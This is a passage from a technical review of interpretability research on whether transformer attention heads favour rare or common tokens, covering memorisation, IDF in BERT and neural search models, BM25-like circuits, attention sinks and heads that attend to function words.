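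Other experiments suggest that memorisation does not need a dedicated attention head. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers continued training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with its attention heads frozen. When a sequence appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the model still memorised 40 of its tokens on average, about 80 per cent as many as when all weights could change. When the sequence appeared once in every 50,000 examples, neither this model nor one in which only the heads could change was able to memorise it.

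This result shows that attention doesn't have to learn something new for each memorised text, but it is compatible with the signature proposal. A head that had learned to attend to rare words during ordinary training could supply the signature without changing, and the feed-forward layers could learn to link that signature to the text.

Recitation seems to depend on many parts of a model, which is the larger difficulty for the idea of a single memorisation head. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises evidence that many token sequences in a prefix act as triggers, and that switching off attention in the highest layers can also reduce recitation. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant heads suppresses recitation in GPT-2 XL and two larger Pythia models.

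### Rare-word preferences and other roles in the same head

A token's corpus frequency is fixed, so a head can respond to it most easily in the first layer, where each vector still represents one token and its position. Consistent with this, Kamoda and colleagues found that attention scores in head 7 of GPT-2's first layer correlate with token frequency. They calculated these scores from the model's weights, so the result does not depend on adding up attention across texts.

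But the same head was the best of the 12 at linking tokens that often occur side by side. Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's token-matching scores picked out frequent pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88. Its strongest matches for "Jackson" included "Michael", "Peter" and "Jesse", and those for "chloride" included "aluminum" and "sodium". A general preference for rare tokens may help the head link such pairs by keeping weight off nearby commas and articles. If so, the correlation with frequency would be a by-product of this linking.

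It seems to be normal for a head to combine unrelated tasks. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "the current sentence is a question". For each head, the researchers inspected the ten features to which it contributed the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90 per cent of the heads have at least two unrelated tasks.

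The features of head 2 in layer 10 suggested that it both copied digits from earlier in a text and completed web addresses. Kissane and colleagues confirmed this by writing test texts for each task and disabling the layer's heads one at a time. Disabling head 2 harmed the model's predictions most on both tasks.

The survey's list of recurring roles for GPT-2 small includes copying prepositions, attending to the previous token and detecting repeated words, but not attending to rare words. This is weak evidence that GPT-2 small has no rare-word head, because the method describes what a head writes, not where it attends. A head that attended to rare words and copied information about them would write something different for "harpoon" than for "Antwerp". Its ten main features might therefore look unrelated, in which case the survey would count it as a head with several roles.

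For the same reason, "rare-word head" could be a misleading name for the heads in the translation models and GPT-Neo. Voita and colleagues tested attention heads for a short list of roles, and a head can pass one of those tests and also do something that nobody tested for.

### Attending to a rare token and predicting one

A model predicts a rare token before it can attend to that token, so studies of how models predict rare tokens are not evidence about attention to them, though they are easily mistaken for it. In "The ship left Antwerp before the storm", the model predicts "Antwerp" at the position of "left", where no head can attend to the name yet. Heads can attend to "Antwerp" only from its own position onwards, and by then the model is predicting other words, most of them common.

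*No Clustering, No Routing* is mainly about prediction. Earlier work by its author and two colleagues, *Emergent Specialization* (2025), had found that some neurons in the final feed-forward network specialise in rare tokens. The later study asked whether particular attention heads send information to these neurons. In Pythia-410M and GPT-2 XL, Jing Liu disabled heads and measured how much the activity of the specialised neurons changed:

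| What was disabled | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 XL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The single head with the largest effect | −7.8% | −8.2% |
| A random head | −7.1% | −7.4% |
| All heads in a layer | −42.1% | −45.3% |
| A component other than attention | −1.3% | −1.1% |

Disabling the most influential head had barely more effect than disabling a random one, so the specialised neurons seem to depend on many heads at once. However, as the study notes, disabling heads one at a time can miss a dedicated group of heads if they can compensate for one another.

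The result is compatible with rare-word heads in early layers. According to its appendix, the study disabled heads in layers 20 to 30, far above the second layer, and measured their effect on neurons at the end of the model. It found similar attention patterns for rare and common tokens, but these patterns do not show how much weight rare tokens receive from other positions.

The definition of "rare" is also unclear. The main text separates rare from common words at the 50th percentile of frequency, which would make many ordinary words rare. The appendix instead compares tokens that occur fewer than 100 times in a large web collection with tokens that occur more than 10,000 times. A preference for truly rare words would be much harder to detect under the first definition.

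Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, extended the work to five Pythia and GPT-2 models with 774 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They defined rare tokens as those below the 15th percentile of frequency, excluding the very rarest because these behaved erratically. Disabling single heads again had small effects, while disabling whole layers had large ones. The paper gives exactly the same correlation, Gini coefficients and p-value for its comparison of attention patterns as *No Clustering, No Routing*, despite the different models and threshold, so those figures should not count as an independent replication.

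### Informative words in newer models

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* that many heads in newer models respond more strongly to specific or rare words. They tested ten models, from BERT to models with about 30 billion parameters. They inserted each of 800 words into 150 questions, such as one about the word's gender, and measured how far each word moved the model's answers from the average over all 800 words. Words with specific meanings or low frequency generally moved the answers more, as a famous name like "Newton" did compared with a common first name. The pattern held when they compared only words with the same number of tokens.

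Cho and colleagues then looked for this difference inside the attention heads. For each head, they found the directions in which its weights respond most strongly to an attended word, and measured how far each word's vector extends along them. The vectors of more informative words extended further, both along the directions that affect the attention score and along those that affect what the head passes on. They conclude that informative words act as sources of information for less informative ones.

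The evidence is better for words' contributions to the output than for their attention weights. At the same attention weight, a word that extends further along the directions for passing on information adds a longer vector to the output, much as rarer tokens do in BERT. Extending further along the directions for the attention score could raise or lower the weight, depending on the attending word, and the length measure does not show which. Cho and colleagues also correlated these lengths with their own measure of information rather than with corpus frequency, so the result cannot separate rare words from words that are merely specific.

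## Search models before and after training

Document search is a good test of the rare-word hypothesis because giving rare words more weight improves search, so training a model for search could teach it to attend to them. Choi and colleagues compared BERT before and after this training. Before training, a word's inverse document frequency (IDF), a measure of its rarity, could be recovered almost perfectly from BERT's token vectors, but the measured attention weights were mostly higher for common words. After training, a few heads clearly gave more weight to rare words, while most of the others favoured common words even more strongly than before.

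### The BM25 formula

BM25, the standard ranking formula of traditional search engines, scores a document *d* for a query *q* by adding up one term for each query word *t*:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

Here f(t,d) is the number of times the word t occurs in document d, |d| is the document's length, L is the average document length in the collection, and k₁ and b are constants that the search engine's designer chooses.

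The fraction is a word count adjusted for repetition and document length. Each further occurrence of a word adds less than the one before. If k₁ is 1 and the document has average length, one occurrence counts as 1, two count as 1.33 and ten as 1.82, and the total always stays below 2. The same number of occurrences also counts for less in a longer document. If k₁ is still 1 and b is 0.5, one occurrence in a document of twice the average length counts as 0.8.

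IDF then multiplies the count. If "in" has an IDF of 0.1 and "Antwerp" an IDF of 6, a single "Antwerp" adds 6 to the score of an average-length document, while "in" adds at most 0.2, however often it appears. An attention head could weight words similarly, because its output is also a weighted sum over words.

### IDF in BERT's vectors

Choi and colleagues used a linear probe to test whether BERT's vectors contain IDF. The probe predicts a token's IDF as a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's vector. They took queries and IDF values from MS MARCO, a large public collection of web searches and documents, and measured how well the probe's predictions correlated with actual IDF on queries left out of its training.

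| Vectors | Correlation with IDF |
| --- | --- |
| Random numbers | 0.04 |
| Word2Vec | 0.78 |
| GloVe | 0.95 |
| BERT, input | 0.97 |
| BERT, after layer 1 | 0.96 |
| BERT, after layer 6 | 0.93 |
| BERT, after layer 12 | 0.80 |

Word2Vec and GloVe are older methods that give each word one fixed vector. The probe failed on random vectors, so its success with BERT depends on information in BERT's vectors. That information may just be word frequency, since the two measures are nearly interchangeable for most words. The correlation falls from layer to layer as each vector incorporates more context.

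### What BERT's attention does with it

Choi and colleagues then correlated the attention weights from [CLS] in the last layer with the IDF of the query's tokens. They did this for the original BERT and for two versions trained for search, one with ordinary fine-tuning and the other with prefix-tuning, which adds learned vectors in front of the text.

| Head | Original BERT | Fine-tuned | Prefix-tuned |
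| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.21 | −0.34 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −0.14 | −0.55 | −0.47 |
| 3 | −0.32 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| 4 | −0.32 | −0.51 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.33 | −0.55 | −0.43 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 7 | −0.34 | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 9 | −0.28 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.52 |
| 11 | −0.25 | −0.55 | −0.35 |
| 12 | −0.05 | 0.14 | −0.15 |
| Average | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.16 |

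In the original BERT, ten of the twelve heads have negative correlations, and the highest correlation is only 0.078. A linear probe can still recover IDF from the vectors entering this layer, so the information was available to these heads.

A small example shows how a head can have this information and not favour rare words. Suppose one entry of each key records rarity, with a value of 1 for "the" and 3 for "Antwerp", and the two keys are otherwise the same. The attention weights then depend on the matching entry of the query (leaving out the division by √d_k):

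| Query entry | Weight on "the" | Weight on "Antwerp" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A probe would find rarity in the keys whether a head favours rare words, ignores rarity or favours common words, so only the attention weights show which it does.

Training for search raised the values for some heads and lowered them for others. Head 9 went from −0.28 to 0.51 with fine-tuning, and head 8 reached 0.53 with prefix-tuning. But in each trained version, eight heads became more negative than in the original BERT, one of them falling to −0.59. The average over all twelve heads hardly changed. Search training made a few heads favour rare words, but it did not shift attention as a whole towards them, at least at this position in the last layer.

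Even these few heads may matter little for the ranking. Both trained versions use the design of ColBERT, a search model that processes the query and the document separately and keeps a vector for every token. Its score is

$$s(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j \cos(q_i, d_j)$$

ColBERT matches each query token with the most similar document token and adds up the similarities. In the last layer, attention from [CLS] can change only the [CLS] vector. The standard ColBERT represents a query by 32 vectors, so this attention affects only one of the 32 similarities in the sum.

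Choi and colleagues also tried to use IDF directly, for example by penalising the model during training if its upper layers lost IDF information. None of their methods improved the ranking. They suggest that BERT may already contain enough of this information.

### A search model that resembles BM25

Attention from [CLS] matters much more in a cross-encoder, which reads the query and document together and calculates its score from the final [CLS] vector. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) traced how one such model, a 12-layer MiniLM trained on MS MARCO, calculates its scores.

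They added a query word, or a word of similar meaning, to the end of a document. For the word "Quebec", for example, they added either "Quebec" or "Toronto". They then used path patching, a refinement of activation patching that lets a head's changed activity reach only one chosen later component. Starting from the final score and working backwards, they found three groups of heads. (Head 10.1 is head 1 of layer 10, with numbering from 0.)

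| Heads | Attention | Correlation of weights with IDF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 matching heads in layers 0 to 8 | between identical or similar words | not reported |
| 8.10 and 9.11 | from every query word to one or two rare query words | 0.78 and 0.83 |
| 10.1, 10.7, 10.4 and 10.10 | from [CLS] to the query words | 0.88, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.21 |

In the matching heads, the total attention from a query word to all the document's tokens gives a rough count of how often that word and similar words appear. When Lu and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with its average, the mean score of documents with an added query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4.

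In layer 10, [CLS] attends to the query words and not directly to the document, so it collects what earlier heads have stored at each query word's position. Head 10.1 takes most from the rarest query words, much as BM25 multiplies each count by IDF. Lu and colleagues describe head 10.10 as attending mainly to common words, but its correlation with IDF is weakly positive. It seems to favour rare words less than the other three heads do, without preferring common ones.

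The embedding matrix, the table of input vectors for all tokens, contains information about each token's rarity. Lu and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split this table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. The largest pattern assigns one number to each token, and that number has a correlation of −0.71 with IDF, so it accounts for about half of IDF's variation. Choi and colleagues' probe did better on BERT, but it could combine all 768 numbers in a token's vector.

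Lu and colleagues tested whether the model uses this number by changing it for one word at a time. For the query "computer science department number", they compared a document that repeated only "computer" with one that repeated only "science". Making "computer" look rarer raised the first document's score more than the second's, and making it look more common had the opposite effect.

*Pathway to Relevance* (2025), the published version of the study, also reports how the edits affected attention. Head 10.1 generally gave a word more weight when the edits raised its stored rarity and less when they lowered it. This is better evidence than a correlation because the word, its position and its part of speech stayed the same. But the trend reversed in places, and the edits scaled the stored number by factors of up to 40, which may push a token's vector far outside its normal range. The number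 may also carry other properties that correlate with frequency.

It is less clear how much of the model's behaviour this mechanism explains. Lu and colleagues built a linear formula from the matching heads' attention and the stored rarity values. Across 12 search collections, the formula's scores had a median correlation of 0.84 with the model's scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25. They also measured ranking quality with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing relevant documents near the top. The model averaged 0.51 and the formula 0.45, but a formula built from random inputs still reached 0.35 because each query had only ten candidate documents to rank. The formula therefore recovers a little over 60 per cent of the model's advantage over random inputs.

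The mechanism may also vary between models. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues examined MiniLM and two larger cross-encoders in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026). They confirmed that matching heads exist and are among the most important components, and found that information about relevance gathers at the query words before it reaches [CLS] in the last few layers. But MiniLM seemed to rely on signs that a document is irrelevant, whereas the larger models relied on signs of relevance.

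### Heads that track repetition

A head can help count how often a query word appears in a document, as BM25 does, without responding to the word's rarity. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) looked for such heads in TAS-B in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*. TAS-B is a search model that processes queries and documents separately and has six layers of 12 heads. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they added "snowfall" to the end of a document and compared it with the same document ending in the filler word "a". They then applied activation patching to one head at a time.

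Four heads (0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8) had large effects on the score. In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added word attended mainly to its earlier occurrences. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 did not attend to copies of the word, and Chen and colleagues suggest that they combine the resulting information into a broader signal of relevance. All four heads strongly affected documents that already ranked high for the query and barely affected those that ranked low.

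Two later studies repeated the experiment. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, found the same four heads. Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, noticed that the original code put the filler word in the wrong place. After correcting it, they found only heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3. When they added the query word at the start of the document instead of the end, the same three heads lowered the score, so their role depends on where the repetition occurs.

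These heads could make attention correlate with TF-IDF through term frequency alone. If "snowfall" occurs three times in a document, its copies attend to one another, while an equally rare word that occurs once gets no attention this way. The experiment cannot show whether the heads also prefer rare words, because Chen and colleagues used the 100 queries whose scores changed most when they added a word, which they note favours words with high IDF. They would have needed to include common query words to compare the two.

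### Rare words in ColBERT's scores

A search model can also give rare words more influence without giving them larger weights. ColBERT's score has no IDF factor and simply adds one similarity for each query token, but the ranking depends only on differences in score between documents. Suppose the best match for "Antwerp" has a similarity of 0.90 in documents that contain the name and 0.40 in those that don't, while the best match for "of" has a similarity of 0.80 in documents that contain it and 0.75 in those that don't. Containing "Antwerp" then raises a document's score by 0.50, while containing "of" raises it by only 0.05.

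Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020), in *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, measured this difference for the words in 400 test queries. In "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", it was 0.11 for "of", 1.14 for "ventricular" and 1.62 for "hypertrophy". Across all words, its correlation with IDF was 0.67. The pattern was already visible in BERT before search training, and training strengthened it for the rarest words. (The measure adds up the tokens of a split word, which raises the figures for long, rare words.)

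The link was weaker when Formal and colleagues removed one query word at a time and checked how far the ranking changed. They scored each removal 1 if the ranking stayed the same and lower if it changed. The score's correlation with IDF was −0.4, so removing rarer words tended to change the ranking more. In "the symptoms of shingles", however, removing "shingles" gave a score of 0.88 and removing "of" gave 0.93, a surprisingly small difference.

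Part of the reason is that BM25 had selected the candidate documents, so many of them probably contained "shingles" anyway. But "of" had also partly replaced the rare word. Its vector mostly matched "shingles" in the documents, so some attention heads must have carried information about "shingles" to the position of "of". This fits the idea that common words take in information from rarer ones, although Formal and colleagues did not measure the attention weights involved.

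Frequent words generally seem to take on more of their context. Formal and colleagues collected each token's vectors from many documents and measured how consistently they pointed in a single direction. This consistency had a correlation of 0.77 with IDF, and search training strengthened the effect. In 2024, *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* found that very common words such as "the" contribute less to late-interaction models' scores than other words do.

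### Learned word weights that do not follow rarity

Search models do not always benefit most from weighting words by rarity. Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026), in *SmallReason-ColBERT*, trained a small ColBERT model with 32 million parameters for questions that require reasoning, then added a gate that gives each query token a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_i = \sigma(W \cdot q_i + b), \qquad s(q,d) = \sum_i w_i \max_j \cos(q_i, d_j)$$

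The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Abdallah and colleagues trained the gate's 129 parameters and kept the rest of the model fixed.

The gate's weights are separate from the model's attention weights. The gate multiplies a similarity score after the model has finished, and its weights need not add up to 1, so they can be high for any number of words at once. Adding the gate left every attention weight in the model unchanged.

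Abdallah and colleagues compared the gate with fixed IDF weights on BRIGHT, a benchmark with 12 sets of difficult search questions. The scores are NDCG@10 multiplied by 100.

| Weights on query words | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| All equal | 19.61 |
| IDF | 20.06 |
| Learned gate | 21.41 |

The learned weights had a rank correlation of only −0.02 with IDF. In a question about Hadley cells in Jupiter's atmosphere, "to" and "What" each got a weight of 1.00, compared with 0.49 for "Hadley" and 0.52 for "Jupiter". Abdallah and colleagues conclude that the gate gives higher weights to words that mark what the question is asking. Their examples support this only partly, since just three tokens in five sampled questions had weights above 0.90, and one was the noun "map".

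The correlation also covers only about 12,000 tokens and uses IDF values from the earth-science collection alone, whereas the gate's largest gains were in programming and mathematics. One set of programming questions accounts for more than half of the total gain.

Rarity may still matter to the model despite the near-zero correlation. The gate multiplies similarities that may already favour rare words, as Formal and colleagues found in an earlier ColBERT, so the gate may have learned to correct for something else. Fixed IDF weights still helped a little, which suggests that the similarities did not fully capture rarity.

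*ColBERT-Att* (Patel and Dutta, 2026) used attention weights to measure the importance of words. It multiplied the similarity between each query token and its matched document token by the exponential of their attention weights. The gains were small. On MS MARCO, the share of relevant documents found in the first 100 results rose from 91.36 to 91.54 per cent. The method could hardly have had a large effect, because the exponentials of small numbers are nearly equal. A token with a weight of 0.05 gets a factor of 1.05, and one with a weight of 0.01 gets 1.01. The small gain is therefore weak evidence about whether attention identifies the important words.

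### What the training task contributes

Choi and colleagues' comparison is the clearest evidence that the training task matters, because all three versions started from the same BERT. After training only to predict missing words, the token vectors already encoded IDF, but the last layer's [CLS] attention did not favour rare words. A few heads began to favour them only after search training. Lu and colleagues found a similar preference in MiniLM, but they examined only the trained search model, so they cannot show when the preference arose.

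Choi and colleagues did not compare search with another fine-tuning task, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning in general. A researcher could fine-tune the same BERT to judge grammar, where words like "the" and "of" matter more, and repeat the measurement. If heads 8 and 9 still came to favour rare words, search training could not be the explanation. Voita and colleagues found a rare-word head in translation models, so such a preference can also develop without search training.

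The gate in SmallReason-ColBERT helped with long questions that require reasoning, but it lowered the average score on a set of more conventional search tasks from 60.9 to 60.0. A preference for rare words that helps one search model may therefore be of little use to another, and these results are even weaker evidence about models trained to write text or hold conversations.

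## Attention to first tokens, punctuation and function words

In most large transformers, start markers, separators and punctuation marks receive the most attention. These tokens are among the most common in a model's input, and they carry little meaning. A single one can receive more attention than all the words of a text combined. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that average attention follows rarity, although it does not show how a model divides the remaining attention among the words.

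### Separators and punctuation in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia extracts through BERT-base. Most extracts were 128 tokens long and contained the separator [SEP] twice, so uniform attention would have given the two separators about 1.6 per cent of the attention. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half. Heads in the early layers often attended to [CLS], and heads in the last layers often attended to full stops and commas.

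Frequency alone does not explain this. Full stops and commas were the most common tokens in the data after "the", yet "the" is not among the tokens that Clark and colleagues single out. [SEP] and [CLS] have another advantage, which is that they occur in every text and BERT's training never hides them. (It hides some of the other tokens for the model to guess.)

Clark and colleagues suggested that an attention head in BERT attends to the separator token, [SEP], when the head's own function does not apply. One head in layer 8, for example, attended from direct objects to their verbs, and from most words other than nouns to [SEP]. They thought it unlikely that [SEP] gathers a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because heads would then attend from [SEP] to the whole passage, and more than 90 per cent of the attention from [SEP] went to separators. They also calculated that, from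 layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, small changes in that attention would hardly affect BERT's prediction error.

### The first token in left-to-right models

In left-to-right models, most of the excess attention goes to the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. To save memory, they let Llama-2-13B attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, but its perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, so lower is better) rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

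Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested whether the sink depends on the text. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight was above 0.3, about four times what it would be if each token in a 64-token text spread its attention evenly. In Llama-3-8B, 99 per cent of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91 per cent on random sequences of tokens. Random tokens are mostly rare ones, so the first token attracts attention whether it is common or rare. When the text was a single token repeated 64 times, no heads had a sink, because every copy has the same vector and the attention is spread among them. In GPT-2 XL, which adds a different vector at each position, 62 per cent of heads still had a sink on the repeated token.

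Attention sinks are widespread. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that gave its first token 46.7 per cent of all attention on average, and 83 per cent in one layer.

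### Somewhere to put unused attention

The most common explanation for attention sinks starts from the softmax function, which makes a head's weights add up to 1. Suppose a head responds to a particular kind of word and a ten-token text contains none. If every token scores 0, each gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds a mixture of irrelevant words to the output. If one token, the sink, always scores 5, it gets 0.94 of the attention and leaves 0.006 for each of the others. Since sinks usually have short value vectors, the head then adds almost nothing. When a word of the right kind appears and scores 8, it gets 0.95 of the attention and the head becomes active.

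Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The start marker has the shortest value vector, and the apostrophe has the longest.

Xiao and colleagues explain that the sink is usually the first token because every later position in a left-to-right model can attend to it. Gu and colleagues tested the role of softmax by training models whose attention weights did not have to add up to 1. No sinks appeared in these models at sizes up to a billion parameters.

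Softmax may not be the whole explanation, however. Mamba, a state-space model, has no softmax attention. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) calculated an equivalent of attention weights for Mamba and found that the first token also received the largest share.

### Limiting how far information spreads

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep a model from mixing information between tokens too much. Over many layers of attention, this mixing can make the tokens' vectors nearly indistinguishable.

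The argument rests on an upper limit for how much a change in one token can affect another. The change travels along every chain of attention weights connecting the two tokens, and the limit depends on the product of the weights in each chain. For example, a chain of two weights of 0.25 has a product of 0.0625. If a sink absorbs 80 per cent of the attention and the other weights shrink in proportion, each weight falls to 0.05 and the product to 0.0025, which is 25 times smaller.

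More layers and longer texts mean more mixing, so larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. Both predictions held. The share of heads that gave the start marker an average weight above 0.8 was 46 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. The paper's introduction describes the last figure as a share of attention, but it is a share of heads. Small models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

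Barbero and colleagues ran a more direct test on Gemma 7B. They changed single words in prompts, such as "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the model when they left out the start marker. This result is harder to interpret because leaving out the marker may also disrupt the model in other ways. In small models they trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker formed an attention sink at whatever token came first.

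### The circuit behind the sink in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model to three interacting parts. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first token's position vector into a vector with a few very large entries. The key matrices of later layers turn those entries into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias, a constant vector that each head adds to all its queries. Because every query contains this bias, every later position gives the first one a high score.

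They then changed one part at a time and measured the average attention weight on the first position from tokens in the second half of 40-token texts. Uniform attention would give a weight of about 0.034.

| Change | Weight on the first position |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's own vector set to zero | 0.561 |
| First position given the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
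| All feed-forward networks skipped | 0.283 |
| Three key-matrix columns for the largest entries set to zero | 0.367 |
| Three random key-matrix columns set to zero | 0.563 |

The attention sink thus forms at the first position almost regardless of which token is there. Kamoda and colleagues found that the query bias also lets a head in GPT-2's first layer give rare tokens higher scores. The query bias can therefore favour rare tokens in one layer and the first position in another.

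Other models must produce their attention sinks differently, since each of these parts is missing from some architecture that still has a sink. Llama, for example, has no query bias.

None of these explanations refers to word frequency. Sinks are common tokens because a sink has to be available whenever a head uses one. The large weights on markers and punctuation are therefore evidence against the rare-word hypothesis, but they don't show that attention favors tokens because they are frequent. Theories of one-layer models predict that attention focuses on frequent tokens early in training. Sinks are a different effect, because they persist and grow stronger as training continues.

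### Sinks in the middle of a text

Excluding the first token does not remove every sink. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran solutions to math problems through 11 families of models. In some families, tokens far into the text became sinks partway through the network. In DeepSeek-14B, tokens at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768 behaved normally up to layer 22. That layer's feed-forward network then gave them long vectors pointing in almost the same direction as the start marker's.

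These later sinks receive less attention than the first token and last between 2 and 22 layers. They appear as the first-token sink weakens, which suggests they partly replace it. They usually fall on tokens with little meaning, but other equally uninformative tokens do not become sinks, so a list of common words would not identify the ones that do. Most models with these later sinks belong to the Qwen family, and Wong and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1 or Phi-4.

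Punctuation also draws extra attention in left-to-right models, though far less than the first token. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that tokens at boundaries in a text receive 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens.

### Models designed to avoid sinks

Some newer models give heads another way to stay inactive. According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a gate that depends on the input, so a head can add nothing regardless of which tokens it attends to. GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash use a learned constant that absorbs attention but isn't tied to any token. LongCat-Flash is trained with a penalty that discourages sinks.

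The learned constant does not always replace the first token as the main sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the constant absorbed most of the unused attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The final design leaves the constant out. Xiao and colleagues had a similar result in 2023 with a fixed outlet, which adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. Their 160-million-parameter model with this outlet still needed several initial tokens to predict long texts well, whereas a model trained with a learned sink token needed only that token.

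These designs complicate comparisons between models. If one model gives its first token half of all attention and another gives it almost none, their average correlations with rarity can differ even if they attend to the other words in the same way. It would be useful to repeat the frequency test that was done on BERT on a model with gated heads, because a researcher would have to exclude much less of the attention.

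### Punctuation in a translation model

The claim that attention rises with frequency appears explicitly in a study of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, state that punctuation receives attention in proportion to its frequency in the training data. They offer no test of this. They did measure how the model divides its attention over an English sentence while it writes the translation, averaged over 1,000 sentences:

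| Translation into | Special tokens, mainly the end marker | Language tags | Punctuation | All other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swahili | 78.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 16.5% |
| Kikuyu | 86.6% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Somali | 82.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Luo | 85.7% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 9.2% |

The table cannot test proportionality because it combines all punctuation marks. A test would need a separate figure for each mark, divided by its number of occurrences and compared with its count in the training data. The table also counts "the" and "of" as content, so it cannot show whether the remaining attention favours rare words. Frequency within the sentences cannot explain the largest difference, since the end marker receives about 83 per cent of the attention and the English language tag about 2 per cent, although each occurs once in every sentence.

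Parts of the text contradict the table. One passage puts content tokens at 30 to 35 per cent of the attention, and another puts the language tag at 40 to 45 per cent. The table is more credible because its rows add up to 100 and it agrees with the paper's abstract.

Mutisya and Mugane recommend removing special tokens, tags and punctuation and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1. This raised their similarity score from 36.7 to 70.7 per cent, which they interpret as recovering a hidden signal. But the score measures how close attention is to uniform, so removing a dominant token raises it almost automatically. In a 22-token sentence where the end marker gets 0.83 of the attention and the other tokens share the rest equally, removing the marker would raise the score from 26 to 100 per cent without changing how the model treats the words.

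### Heads that attend to function words

Function words are common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "because". They have low IDF, but a model needs them to identify a sentence's structure. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on about 76 million words of Wikipedia and on altered versions of the same text. The model trained on the unaltered text chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 72.7 per cent of the time, against 60.7 per cent for a model trained on text without function words and 50 per cent for guessing.

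For each type of grammatical test, the researchers then identified the head most strongly connected to function words. In the models trained on ordinary English, a few heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, ranked first on most tests. When the researchers shuffled the function words or moved them within the sentence, the top-ranked heads were more scattered.

The evidence for this difference is weak. Yang and colleagues measured scatter by entropy, which is low when a few heads dominate. Entropy averaged 2.74 bits for ordinary English and between 2.87 and 4.02 for the altered versions. But the three training runs on ordinary English gave 2.05, 2.47 and 3.71 bits, the last higher than several runs on altered text. The paper describes the pattern as stable, although ordinary English varied more between runs than all but one of the altered versions.

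The method also overstates attention to function words because it uses the larger of the two attention weights between a pair of words, regardless of direction. In "dogs in gardens", a head that attends from "in" back to "dogs" would count as connected to a function word, even though the content word receives the attention.

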